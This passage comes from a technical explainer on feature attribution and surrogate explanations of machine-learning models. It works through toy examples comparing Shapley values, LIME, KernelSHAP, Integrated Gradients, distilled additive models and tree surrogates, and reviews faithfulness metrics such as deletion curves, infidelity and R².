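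Pereira and colleagues report that their students agreed with one type of teacher on 86.6 to 99.9 percent of nodes, but agreement on the original graphs is not a measurement of α. The dataset with the lowest agreement still had some of the most accurate explanations, because the student distinguished the nodes in the patterns that counted as correct answers. Accurate explanations are weak evidence of faithfulness to the teacher here, because a simple baseline that used only the graph's connections, and never the model being explained, identified 90.4 to 99.9 percent of the correct nodes on the six artificial datasets.

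## The error that an additive explanation leaves

Anyone can check a surrogate tree's predictions against the original model's. A list of attributions also gives predictions under Lundberg and Lee's rule, which is to start from the baseline output and add the attribution of every feature that is present. Completeness guarantees that the result is right when all the features are present and when none are. The result can be wrong when only some are present, as when a rejected applicant wonders what would happen if one of her missed payments were gone.

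### Two additive fits of one function

For f at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give the additive model 3·x1 + 4·x2. Least squares gives −1 + 3·x1 + 4·x2, the additive model with the smallest mean squared error over the four inputs.

| Model | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | |
| Complete: 3·x1 + 4·x2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
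| Least squares: −1 + 3·x1 + 4·x2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The complete version is exact at two inputs and wrong by 2 at the other two. The least-squares version is wrong by 1 at every input, including (1,1), the one it is supposed to explain. Requiring an exact sum therefore doubles the mean squared error in this example, from 1 to 2.

An additive model g cannot match f at all four inputs, because g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0) is always zero, while the same combination for f is 4. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 4. Least squares spreads this total evenly, with an error of 1 at each input. Completeness allows no error at (0,0) or (1,1), so the complete version has an error of 2 at each of the other two inputs. The mean absolute error is 1 either way, so the harm from requiring an exact sum depends on how much worse one considers a single error of 2 than two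 errors of 1. Without the interaction, the two versions would coincide, and requiring an exact sum would add no error.

Other complete lists have larger errors. The list (1, 6), which comes from a single order of arrival, has a mean squared error of 4, and the list (7, 0) has a mean squared error of 10. With two features, the Shapley values are always the complete list with the smallest mean squared error.

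The error rises steeply when an interaction involves more features. Suppose a model returns 1 if ten features are all present and 0 otherwise. Each feature's Shapley value is 0.1, so when five features are present, their values add up to a prediction of 0.5, but the model returns 0. Over all 1,024 combinations, the mean squared error of these predictions is 0.274. The best additive model has an error of about 0.00097, which is about 280 times smaller.

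But a list of ten zeros has almost as small an average error as that best model. It is wrong for only one of the 1,024 combinations, but that is the one whose prediction needs explaining. A small average error over all combinations is therefore a doubtful goal in itself, and most methods weight some combinations more than others.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, fits an additive model to one prediction directly:

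1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies with random parts removed. A removed word gets a count of zero, and a removed patch takes the average colour of its neighbours.
3. Run the model on every copy, and give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs and report its coefficients as attributions.

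The fit minimises

Σ π(z)·[v(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where z records which parts are present, v(z) is the model's output for that copy, π(z) is the copy's weight and Ω penalises complexity. If the weights are equal and the penalty allows only one feature, the fit for f is 0.5 + 4·x2, which is the same model as the one-split tree.

Without the penalty, the weights decide where the 4 points of unavoidable error go. Each input takes a share in proportion to 1/π, so inputs with little weight get large errors:

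| Weights on (1,1); (1,0) and (0,1); (0,0) | Fitted model | Size of error at (1,1); (1,0) and (0,1); (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1; 1; 1 | −1 + 3·x1 + 4·x2 | 1; 1; 1 |
| 1; 1/2; 1/4 | −1.78 + 3.67·x1 + 4.67·x2 | 0.44; 0.89; 1.78 |
| 1; 1; 0 | −4 + 5·x1 + 6·x2 | 0; 0; 4 |
| infinite; 1/2; infinite | 3·x1 + 4·x2 | 0; 2; 0 |

The second row is typical of LIME, whose weights shrink as more features are removed. Its attributions sum to 8.33, but the output rises by only 7 from (0,0) to (1,1), and the fitted model returns 6.56 at (1,1). If removing a feature divided the weight by ten instead of two, the attributions would be 4.64 and 5.64. As the divisor grows, they approach 5 and 6, the occlusion attributions in the third row. Changing the width of LIME's neighbourhood therefore changes the attributions, even with unlimited samples.

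The last row is KernelSHAP. Lundberg and Lee looked for the weights that would make this regression return Shapley values, and proved that for n features they are

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n,s)·s·(n − s)],

where s is the number of features present and C(n,s) is the number of sets of that size. There is no complexity penalty. When s is 0 or n, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to be exact at the baseline and at the input. In practice a program imposes these two conditions directly. For f they fix the constant at 0 and make the second coefficient 7 minus the first. That leaves one unknown, a, and minimising (1 − a)² + (2 − (7 − a))² gives a = 3.

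KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric. With ten features, a copy with one feature present gets the same weight as a copy with nine, and 70 times the weight of a copy with five. LIME gives the copy with one feature hardly any weight. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are heuristic, and that its attributions therefore violate completeness or consistency. This objection matters to someone who wants to divide the output among the features, but someone who only cares about small departures from the input has a reason to prefer LIME's weights.

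KernelSHAP returns exact Shapley values if it uses every combination of features, however badly its linear model fits. The mean squared error was 2 for f and 0.274 for the ten-feature model, but the Shapley values were correct in both cases. A poor fit means that the model being explained has interactions, not that the attributions are wrong.

### One recipe for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this view to methods that involve no regression. They define local function approximation as choosing, from a class of simple models, the one with the smallest expected loss over random variations of the input. Eight methods turn out to be linear approximations of this kind, differing only in the variations and the loss:

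| Method | Variations of the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Gaussian noise added | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | Gaussian noise added | Gradients |
| Plain gradients | Gaussian noise added, shrinking to nothing | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | All features multiplied by one random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
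| Input times Gradient | The same, with the number close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Random features set to zero, with different weights | Outputs |

The gradient methods fit the framework because a linear model has a constant gradient, and the constant that best approximates a varying gradient in mean squared error is its average. Along the line from (0,0) to (1,1), the gradient of f for x1 rises steadily from 1 to 5. Integrated Gradients replaces it with the average, 3, which leaves a mean squared error of 4/3. Since a model's constant term does not affect its gradient, Han and colleagues suggest setting that term to the model's output at zero. DeepLIFT and FullGrad fall outside the framework.

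Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns an explanation's loss outside the chosen variations. Each simple model has a largest loss over all inputs; let d be the smallest of these. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d. For f and squared error, d is 1, because the sizes of the four errors total at least 4, so they cannot all be smaller than 1. The occlusion model above, for example, is exact at (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1), but its squared error at (0,0) is 16.

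No simple model can keep its loss below d everywhere, so every explanation has a loss of at least d at some input, and any neighbourhood that includes this input is enough to prove the theorem. Users can learn only a limited amount from the theorem, because the input may never occur and d may be tiny. If the model being explained is linear, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

Han and colleagues base their advice on this last case and recommend methods that exactly recover the model when it belongs to the simple class. For a model 3·x at x = 2, plain gradients and SmoothGrad return the weight, 3. Integrated Gradients, Input times Gradient, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return 6, the weight times the input. Han and colleagues therefore advise against the second group for continuous features unless one changes the loss.

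For Integrated Gradients, the change is to leave out the multiplication by the input, so the attributions no longer sum to the output difference. The 6 measures the feature's contribution, and the 3 measures the model's sensitivity to it. The principle favours sensitivity, so it gives someone dividing up a premium no reason to switch methods.

Han and colleagues' second objection to removing features is harder to avoid, because it concerns what the model does between the feature's original value and zero. The model sin(πx) returns 0 at x = 1 and 0 again when the feature is set to zero, so every method that only removes features gives the feature an attribution of 0, although the output rises and falls between the two points. Binary features have no values in between, and for them Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. They found no suitable method among the eight for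 features with several discrete values.

They tested the theorem on a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. For 100 test inputs, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how far the prediction moved. When they set those features to zero, the methods based on removing or scaling features did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. A benchmark that uses only one kind of alteration therefore favours methods based on that kind.

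### Distilled additive models and averaged Shapley values

The additive models described so far each explain one input. An additive model can also imitate a network over a whole dataset, with one curve per feature instead of one number. A curve for income, for example, might show that the predicted risk falls quickly as income rises to $40,000 and hardly at all after that.

There are several ways to get such curves. One is to distil the network into an additive model. Another is to calculate Shapley values for many inputs, then average a feature's attributions across all inputs that have the same value of that feature. A third is partial dependence, which sets the feature to a given value in every row of data and averages the network's outputs.

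Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, compared these on five datasets. Their teachers were networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. The students used boosted trees, each limited to a single feature. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) between each explanation and the network, where lower is better:

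| Dataset | Distilled additive model | Averaged Shapley values | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scores | 1.74 | 4.83 | 3.85 |
| Magic | 1.78 | 2.15 | 3.17 |
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| FICO credit data | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Errors can be compared only within a row, because the outputs have different scales. On the loan scores, the averaged Shapley values approximate the network with nearly three times the error of the distilled model, while on the FICO data the two errors are almost the same. Distilled models built from smooth curves had almost the same errors as those built from trees, so the advantage comes from fitting the network's outputs, not from using trees.

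A distilled model should win this comparison, since its training minimises the very error that the table reports. The size of the gap on the loan scores needs more explanation. With all four inputs equally likely, f can be written as an average of 2.5 plus three terms:

- 1.5 if x1 is 1 and −1.5 if it is 0
- 2 if x2 is 1 and −2 if it is 0
- 1 if the two features are equal and −1 if they differ

The third term is the part of the interaction that no additive model can reproduce, and it equals the error of the least-squares fit. The Shapley values give half of it to each feature. The Shapley value of x1 is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 at (1,1) and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 at (1,0), which average to 1.5 because the 0.5 terms cancel. Averaging the Shapley values this way for every value of x1 and x2 gives the model −1 + 3·x1 + 4·x2, which is the least-squares fit.

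The same cancellation occurs in any model with independent features. Averaged Shapley values and partial dependence then both give the best possible additive model, so distillation can do better only through sampling error. The gap on the loan scores must therefore come from correlated features or from averages that are noisy because few applicants share exactly the same income.

Interactions between features also contribute to the error. For a much smaller network with 8 hidden units, trained on the same loan data, the error was 1.15 for the distilled model and 1.28 for averaged Shapley values. The correlations in the data were the same, but the smaller network was easier to approximate additively. If a model has no interactions, a feature's marginal Shapley values depend only on that feature, so averaging them loses no information.

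*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the same work, compares the explanations with the true labels instead of the network's outputs. On the loan scores, the distilled model has an RMSE of 2.35 and the averaged Shapley values 5.10, compared with 1.91 for the network. The ranking is the same as in the comparison with the network's outputs, but accuracy on the labels is a weaker test of an explanation because a model can do well on it without matching the network. On the pneumonia and FICO data, the distilled model predicts the labels slightly better than its teacher does, which a perfect copy could not do.

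Shapley values are also meant to explain one input at a time, not to be averaged. When each input keeps its own values, their RMSE is 1.99 on the loan scores and 0.37 on the bike rentals, almost the same as the network's own 1.91 and 0.38. This follows from completeness, so it would be true of any other complete list of attributions. Tan and colleagues recommend Shapley values for individual predictions and distillation for a picture of the whole model.

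An additive explanation can expose behaviour that nobody intended. In the FICO data, the predicted risk was supposed to fall as the time since an applicant's most recent credit account grew, but all the additive explanations showed it rising. When Tan and colleagues varied this feature in the network itself, the output rose with it for 70 percent of applicants. The additive curve showed this general tendency but did not describe the other 30 percent, for whom the effect depended on their other features.

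### Adding the interactions

An explanation can correct this error by including interactions. For f with baseline (0,0), it can assign 1 to x1, 2 to x2 and 4 to the pair. These values still total 7, and they now give the right output for all four inputs.

Suppose that, in the loan example, missed payments alone would raise an applicant's estimated risk by 5 points above the baseline of 10 percent, low income alone would raise it by 3, and their interaction adds another 12. Her estimated risk is then 30 percent. The Shapley values are 11 for missed payments and 9 for low income. Subtracting the 11 points gives a risk of 19 percent without the missed payments, but the list with the interaction gives the correct figure of 13 percent.

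A feature's Shapley value is its own term plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in. Readers can separate the two only if the interactions are reported separately, and the size of an interaction depends on the baseline. Relative to (0,0), the interaction in f at (1,1) is 4 points. Relative to the average over all four inputs, it is 1 point, and the features' own terms are 1.5 and 2. For either baseline, the list of own terms and the interaction is complete, and splitting the interaction equally between the features gives the Shapley values.

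An additive model captures whatever part of an interaction its single-feature curves can represent, and the rest becomes error. Tan and colleagues showed this with artificial functions of ten features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Their distilled tree-based model had an RMSE of 0.08 against a network trained on an additive function. When they added three interactions to the function and trained a new network, the error rose to 0.35. One of the interactions, x1·x2, averages zero for any given value of either feature, because the other is as often negative as positive. The curves for x1 and x2 therefore showed no sign of the interaction, and all of it went into the error. Another interaction, between x3 and x4, added a peak at zero to the curve for x4.

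The benefit of including interactions varies a lot between real datasets. In Tan and colleagues' later version, adding terms for pairs of features reduced the distilled model's RMSE against the labels from 0.98 to 0.60 on the bike rentals and from 2.35 to 2.13 on the loan scores, but made practically no difference on the other three datasets. The most important pair for bike rentals is the hour and whether it is a working day. Demand peaks from 7 to 9 a.m. and from 5 to 7 p.m. on working days, but around midday at weekends. A single curve for the hour has to average these two patterns. The pair also interacts with temperature, and terms for pairs cannot capture this three-way interaction.

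The number of terms grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations in all. If an explanation omits some terms, its error for any set of present features is the sum of the omitted terms within that set. The size of the error is therefore at most the sum of the absolute values of all the omitted terms. This bound is useful only if the omitted terms have been estimated, which takes about as much work as including them.

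Interactions also make an explanation harder to read, and this may outweigh the gain in fidelity. Tan and colleagues gave 24 people with some training in machine learning either five additive curves or a tree of depth 4, both distilled from the network for bike rentals. The two had similar accuracy:

| Task | Additive curves | Tree of depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the two most important features correctly | 75% | 58% |
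| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Mentioned rush hour or commuting | 42% | 0% |
| Calculated how a change in temperature affects the prediction | 33% | 25% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

The additive curves did better on every task, but with so few people in each group, the difference between 33 and 25 percent is about one person. In a second group of 14, who saw explanations with only two features, everyone with a tree calculated the change correctly, compared with 14 percent of those with curves. A small tree gives the new prediction directly, whereas a reader of curves has to measure the difference between two heights on a graph. The tree of depth 4 also shows some interactions that the curves omit, but none of the tasks required people to notice them.

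### Groups of features

Terms for pairs are not enough to capture interactions among many features. In the model that returns 1 only if ten features are all present, the only nonzero term relative to the empty baseline is the one for all ten features together.

No complete list of single-feature attributions can describe this model well. Each feature is present in 512 of the 1,024 combinations, and the attributions sum to 1, so the list's predictions sum to 512 across all combinations. The model's outputs sum to 1. The absolute errors therefore total at least 511, an average of almost half a point per combination, however the credit is divided among the features. With n features, the minimum total error is 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, which roughly doubles with each extra feature.

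If a group counts only when all its members are present, a single attribution of 1 to the whole group has no error. Groups may overlap, and a feature may have its own attribution. In the list for f, for example, the attributions 1, 2 and 4 belong to {x1}, {x2} and {x1, x2}. If a model's output depends on a few groups, a list of those groups can be short and exact even when the groups are large.

One way to give a group of features an attribution is to add up its members' attributions, as the surgery study did for the features extracted from one signal. This sum includes the members' shares of interactions with features outside the group, and it doesn't show what happens when only part of the group is present. For example, the Shapley values of x1 and x2 relative to (0,0) sum to 7, but a reader who sees only that total can't tell whether removing x1 would lower the output by 1, 5 or 7.

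The right groups are hard to find because n features have 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups. People can sometimes choose groups in advance, for example by grouping the pixels of one object or the words of one phrase. If they choose badly, the model may depend on half of one group and half of another, and the bound above then applies to groups instead of features.

Another approach divides the inputs instead of the features. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) samples points across the whole input space, runs the model on them, and keeps splitting the space until, in each region, either a linear model explains 95 percent of the variance or too few points remain. The explanation of an input is the list of coefficients in its region. As with the model-based trees described earlier, one split on x2 is enough for f, and the coefficient of x1 is 1 on one side and 5 on the other. These coefficients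 are sensitivities, so they don't sum to the output difference, but unlike with LIME, the reader knows exactly where they apply.

GLEAMS can explain further inputs without running the model again, whereas Visani and colleagues note that LIME generates 5,000 new points for every input it explains. The quality of GLEAMS's explanations depends heavily on the data. Visani and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the size of each attribution and how much the prediction depended on that feature within the region. The correlation was 0.77 for GLEAMS and 0.53 for SHAP on a network that rates wines, but −0.19 for GLEAMS and 0.82 for SHAP on one that predicts house prices. They blame GLEAMS's low correlation on the larger number of features in the house-price data, which makes the network's output harder to cover with a limited number of points and regions.

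### Trees fitted to masked outputs

GLEAMS fits its surrogate to ordinary inputs. One can also fit a surrogate to masked outputs, which are the model's outputs for one input with different features removed. LIME and KernelSHAP do this with a linear surrogate. Trees can do it as well, and unlike a linear model they can represent interactions. The procedure combines a surrogate model with attributions:

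1. Draw a few thousand random sets of features, and run the model with only those features present.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from which features are present.
3. Calculate the trees' Shapley values or interactions exactly, which TreeSHAP and similar algorithms can do quickly.

The expensive model runs only in the first step.

The result describes the trees, and whether it also describes the model depends on the residual. Suppose that for f at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), the fit stops after one split on x2, with outputs of 0.5 and 4.5. The Shapley values of this tree are 0 for x1 and 4 for x2. Their sum of 4 satisfies completeness for the tree, but completeness for f requires 7, and the missing 3 points all belong to x1.

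Comparing the trees' total with f(x) − f(x′) is a partial check on their accuracy. A program can compute this difference with two runs of the model. But forcing the trees to be exact at x and x′, as KernelSHAP does with its linear model, makes the total correct even if the trees are inaccurate elsewhere. KernelSHAP's attributions are still correct because its weights make the coefficients exact Shapley values despite the linear model's poor fit. Trees have no such guarantee, so without a correction, the accuracy of their attributions depends on how well they fit the model.

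Shapley values are linear, so adding the residual's Shapley values to those of the trees corrects the error. One can estimate the residual's values by adding features in random orders and recording how the residual changes as each feature is added. Witter and colleagues' estimator belongs to this family of methods.

The advantage over plain sampling comes from the size of the residual. Sampling orders for f gives x1 either 1 or 5, so each draw is 2 points away from the correct value of 3. Now suppose that boosted trees have learned x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x1·x2, which underestimates the interaction by 1. Their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.5, half a point too low for each feature. The residual is x1·x2, and one order gives the whole point to whichever feature arrives last:

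| Estimate | x1, if x1 arrives first | x1, if x2 arrives first | Average | Standard error with M orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2/√M |
| Trees alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0, but always wrong by 0.5 |
| Trees with correction | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5/√M |

The corrected estimate is right on average, and it needs one sixteenth as many orders as plain sampling to reach a given precision. With 100 orders, its standard error is 0.05. The error of the uncorrected trees is ten times as large, and sampling more orders does not reduce it. As with ApproShapley, the attributions sum to exactly 7 for every order.

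With a poor surrogate, the correction removes the bias but does not reduce the sampling error. The one-split tree has learned none of the interaction, so a single order gives corrected attributions of either (1, 6) or (5, 2), the same as sampling without a tree. An overfitted surrogate can increase the sampling error if it has learned interactions that the model does not have.

The correction should use different sets from those used to fit the trees. Large trees can reproduce their training outputs almost perfectly, so the residual on those sets would be close to zero even if it were large elsewhere, and the correction would leave most of the error in place. New sets require extra runs of the model, so a fixed number of runs has to be divided between fitting the surrogate and correcting it.

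Even with exact Shapley values, the list does not describe the model accurately. The exact values, 3 and 4, predict an output of 3 at (1,0), where f returns 1. This error comes from the interaction. The trees' interaction terms can help by adding an approximate term of 3 for the pair. Together with the trees' terms of 1 and 2, this term gives the correct output at three of the four inputs and 6 instead of 7 at (1,1). The explanation can list the remaining error of 1 point on its own line.

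## How faithfulness is measured for each kind of explanation

The function f has only four possible inputs, so anyone can check an explanation of it against every output. A network that reads 10,000 pixels has too many possible inputs to check, so researchers test its explanations on a sample. They usually test attributions on altered copies of one input, and surrogates on ordinary inputs that the surrogate has not seen before.

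### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and plots the model's output after each removal. The output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve counts as more faithful, as in Achtibat and colleagues' test of AttnLRP. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order, so a larger area is better. Sarpong and Commey describe a version that measures comprehensiveness, the fall in output after removing the top features, and sufficiency, the fall when only the top features remain.

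For f at (1,1), the outputs are 7, 1 and 0 if x2 is removed first, and 7, 2 and 0 if x1 is removed first. The curve depends only on the order of the features, so any list that ranks x2 above x1 gets the better score, including the Shapley values (3, 4), the occlusion attributions (5, 6) and the dice attributions (1.75, 5.25).

The best order for deleting features may not be the best order for inserting them. Suppose that having x1, x2 or both present raises the output by 1, and x3 adds another 0.6. The deletion score is best if x3 is removed first, since removing only one of x1 and x2 doesn't change the output. The insertion score is best if x1 or x2 is added first, since either raises the output by 1, while x3 raises it by only 0.6.

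Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion with Integrated Gradients on an image of a handwritten digit by removing pixels in the order each method ranked them. The output at first fell faster with occlusion's ranking, but after about 20 pixels Integrated Gradients did better. Occlusion measures the effect of removing each pixel alone, so it works best while most of the image is still intact.

Deletion tests are still common. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes whole sentences from a prompt, then measures how likely the model still is to generate its original answer. Adding the paper's graphs to five existing attribution methods improved the score in all 40 comparisons, which covered two datasets and two language models.

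These tests must replace each removed feature with something, so they share the out-of-distribution problem of marginal Shapley values. When grey squares cover parts of a photograph, the model's output may fall because the photograph looks damaged, not because the squares hide something important. Han and colleagues found that the tests also favour attribution methods that use the same replacement values. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues showing that such tests rank explanation methods inconsistently.

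### Removing features and retraining

Remove-and-retrain, which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It removes the top-ranked features from every training and test input, trains a new model on the altered data and records how much accuracy falls. The new model has seen such inputs during training, so a drop in accuracy reflects missing information.

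But the results then describe the new model, not the original. On the earlier correlated data, which contain only (0,0) and (1,1), suppose the original model is 7·x1, whose correct attributions at (1,1) are (7, 0). After x1 is removed, the new model can learn 7·x2 and be just as accurate, so the correct attributions get the worst possible score. The test favours attributions that credit every redundant copy of a feature, even copies the original model does not use. Removing features can also leak information. If an explanation selects different pixels for cats and dogs, the new model can learn to tell them apart by which pixels are missing.

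### Tests that use the size of attributions

Ancona and colleagues define attributions as satisfying Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the attributions in the set add up to the fall in output when those features are set to their baseline values. Completeness is the case where the set contains all the features. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. For f at (1,1), its attributions of 5 and 6 are correct for removing one feature, but their total of 11 is more than the fall of 7 from removing both. The Shapley values, 3 and 4, add up to 7, but each is too small for removing its feature alone.

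Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they study satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly. They therefore measure how close each method comes. For each input, they draw 100 random sets of n features and calculate the correlation between the sum of the attributions in each set and the fall in output. They average the results over 1,000 inputs from each dataset, with n ranging from one feature to about 80 percent of them.

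Occlusion was best for the smallest sets, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. On simple models, the correlation was still fairly high for medium-sized sets. Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effects of many features. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave very similar results except in a recurrent network, where DeepLIFT is not complete. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods had nearly perfect correlations for almost every n, which suggests that each word contributed independently of the others. On Inception V3, a much more complex image network, all the gradient-based methods poorly predicted whether removing features would raise or lower the output.

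In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) use the same correlation for a single set size and call it faithfulness. They leave the choice of baseline to the user and warn that a random sample of sets may give an inaccurate estimate.

These correlations cannot detect a wrong total. Adding 10 to every attribution raises the sum for every set of n features by 10n, which doesn't change the correlation. Doubling every attribution doesn't change it either. A list of attributions can therefore have a perfect correlation without being complete, and rescaling the list to make it complete does not improve its correlation.

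Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, does penalise attributions of the wrong size. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in output:

E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change to the input, φ lists the attributions per unit of change, and I·φ is the sum of their feature-by-feature products. For f at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), removing a feature changes its value by 1, so I·φ is the sum of the removed features' attributions. The table gives scores for four lists of attributions. The third and fourth columns give mean squared errors, and the last column averages over removing neither feature, only x1, only x2, or both.

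| Attributions of x1 and x2 | Area under deletion curve | Error, one feature removed | Error, both removed | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 (Shapley values, Integrated Gradients) | 2.25 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5, 6 (occlusion) | 2.25 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 3.67, 4.67 (lowest infidelity) | 2.25 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| 1.75, 5.25 (dice) | 2.25 | 5.56 | 0 | 2.78 |

The list with the lowest infidelity sums to 8.33, so it is not complete. The dice's list scores better than occlusion, although occlusion would score perfectly if the test removed only one feature at a time. If the test always removed every feature, every complete list would score perfectly. Sarpong and Commey note that some evaluations use completeness as a metric in this way, and that methods designed to be complete pass trivially.

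An infidelity score therefore means little unless the reader knows which changes the test made to the input. Removing many features at once also produces inputs less like the training data, so results for large sets of features are the most likely to be distorted.

### Agreement and R²

For a surrogate of a classifier, fidelity is usually measured as agreement, the share of test inputs for which the surrogate and the original predict the same class. For numerical outputs, it is usually measured as R². Both depend heavily on the test inputs. If a lender's model approves 95 percent of applicants, a tree that approves everyone agrees with it 95 percent of the time but cannot explain any of the rejections.

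For the one-split tree in the running example, R² is 0.55 over all four inputs. Among the inputs where x2 is 1, it is zero, because f returns 2 and 7 and the tree returns their mean, 4.5, for both. It is also zero where x2 is 0, so the tree explains only the difference between the two groups. The tree trained only on (0,0) and (1,1) has an R² of 1 on those inputs and −0.38 on all four.

The size of the surrogate also matters. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates for 32 clinical models that it could only query. Their mean R² was 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's surrogates. Their average error was 0.126 in log-odds, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's, or about 3 and 5 percentage points for a patient whose risk is near 50 percent. But the language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared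 with 42 for the analyst's, so some of the improvement may be due to their length.

A surrogate with high fidelity can still miss what makes the original model useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained neural networks, fitted a linear surrogate to each one's predictions, and compared both with an ordinary linear regression trained on the data. The results for predicting medical insurance costs were:

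| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Surrogate with network | 0.92 |
| Network with true costs | 0.87 |
| Linear regression with true costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate with true costs | 0.67 |

The network explains 9 percentage points more of the variance in costs than the linear regression does. The surrogate misses 8 percent of the variance in the network's predictions, which is enough to account for most of this gain.

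This does not explain why the surrogate did worse than the linear regression. If the surrogate's errors in imitating the network were unrelated to the network's own errors, the surrogate's R² with the true costs would be about 0.8. It was 0.67, so the two kinds of error must often have been in the same direction. For example, where the network's prediction was too low, the surrogate's tended to be lower still. This may be peculiar to one network and dataset, so it is weak evidence that surrogates generally do worse than simple models trained on the data.

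Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of the income distribution. The surrogate's fidelity, measured as the R² between its predictions and the network's, was about 0.65 both on new homes from this range and on homes in the top 10 percent, but only 0.289 in the bottom 10 percent. Despite similar fidelity in the middle range and the top 10 percent, the surrogate predicted actual prices less accurately than the network in the former and more accurately in the latter.

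This matters to people who read the surrogate to see what the network has learned about insurance costs that a simpler model has not, but it doesn't make the surrogate a bad description of the network.

### Scoring both kinds of explanation on the same inputs

If Integrated Gradients has a faithfulness correlation of 0.8 and a surrogate tree has an R² of 0.9, the tree is not necessarily more faithful. The correlation measures how well the attributions track changes to one prediction, regardless of scale. R² measures how closely the tree's outputs match the model's across many ordinary inputs, and it does depend on scale. Calculating R² for the attributions on ordinary inputs would not help, because complete attributions always add up to the model's output, so the R² would always be 1.

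A fairer test turns both explanations into predictors:

1. Choose an input and a baseline, and draw random sets of features to keep.
2. Run the original model with only those features present.
3. Predict each output from the attributions by adding those of the features that remain to the baseline output. Predict it from the tree by running the tree on the same altered input.
4. Calculate R² for both, and report the size of each explanation.

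For f at (1,1), with all four sets equally likely, the results are:

| Explanation | Size | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree split on x2 | 2 leaves | 3.25 | 0.55 |
| Shapley values or Integrated Gradients | 2 attributions | 2 | 0.72 |
| Least-squares additive model | 2 coefficients and a constant | 1 | 0.86 |
| Tree split on x2, then on x1 where x2 is 1 | 3 leaves | 0.125 | 0.98 |

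Completeness has a practical advantage here, because complete attributions give the same predictions whether one adds them to the baseline output or subtracts them from the output being explained. Occlusion's attributions are incomplete, and its predictions have a mean squared error of 12 if one adds the attributions to the baseline output of 0, but 4 if one subtracts them from the output of 7 at (1,1).

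Whether a tree or a list of attributions explains a model better depends on the model. A tree with 11 leaves exactly describes a model that returns 1 only when ten features are all present, while no list of ten attributions approximates it closely. When ten features each add a fixed amount to the output, ten attributions are exact, but an exact tree needs 1,024 leaves.

The nearest published experiments deal with language models. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, introduced a method that searches for important interactions between words, and predicts the model's output from them. They compared it with additive explanations on film reviews by masking words at random. The table gives the average R² over 10,000 masked versions of each review:

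| Words in review | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf values | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

A negative R² means that the predictions are worse than always predicting the average output. Kang and colleagues do not find SHAP's results surprising, because Shapley values are designed to add up to the right total, not to predict outputs for masked inputs. For the model that requires ten features, even exact Shapley values have an R² of about −280. But the SHAP values in the experiment were estimates, and the test does not separate estimation error from the limits of exact Shapley values. The Banzhaf values had an advantage, because Kang and colleagues fitted them to the same kind of random masks used in the test.

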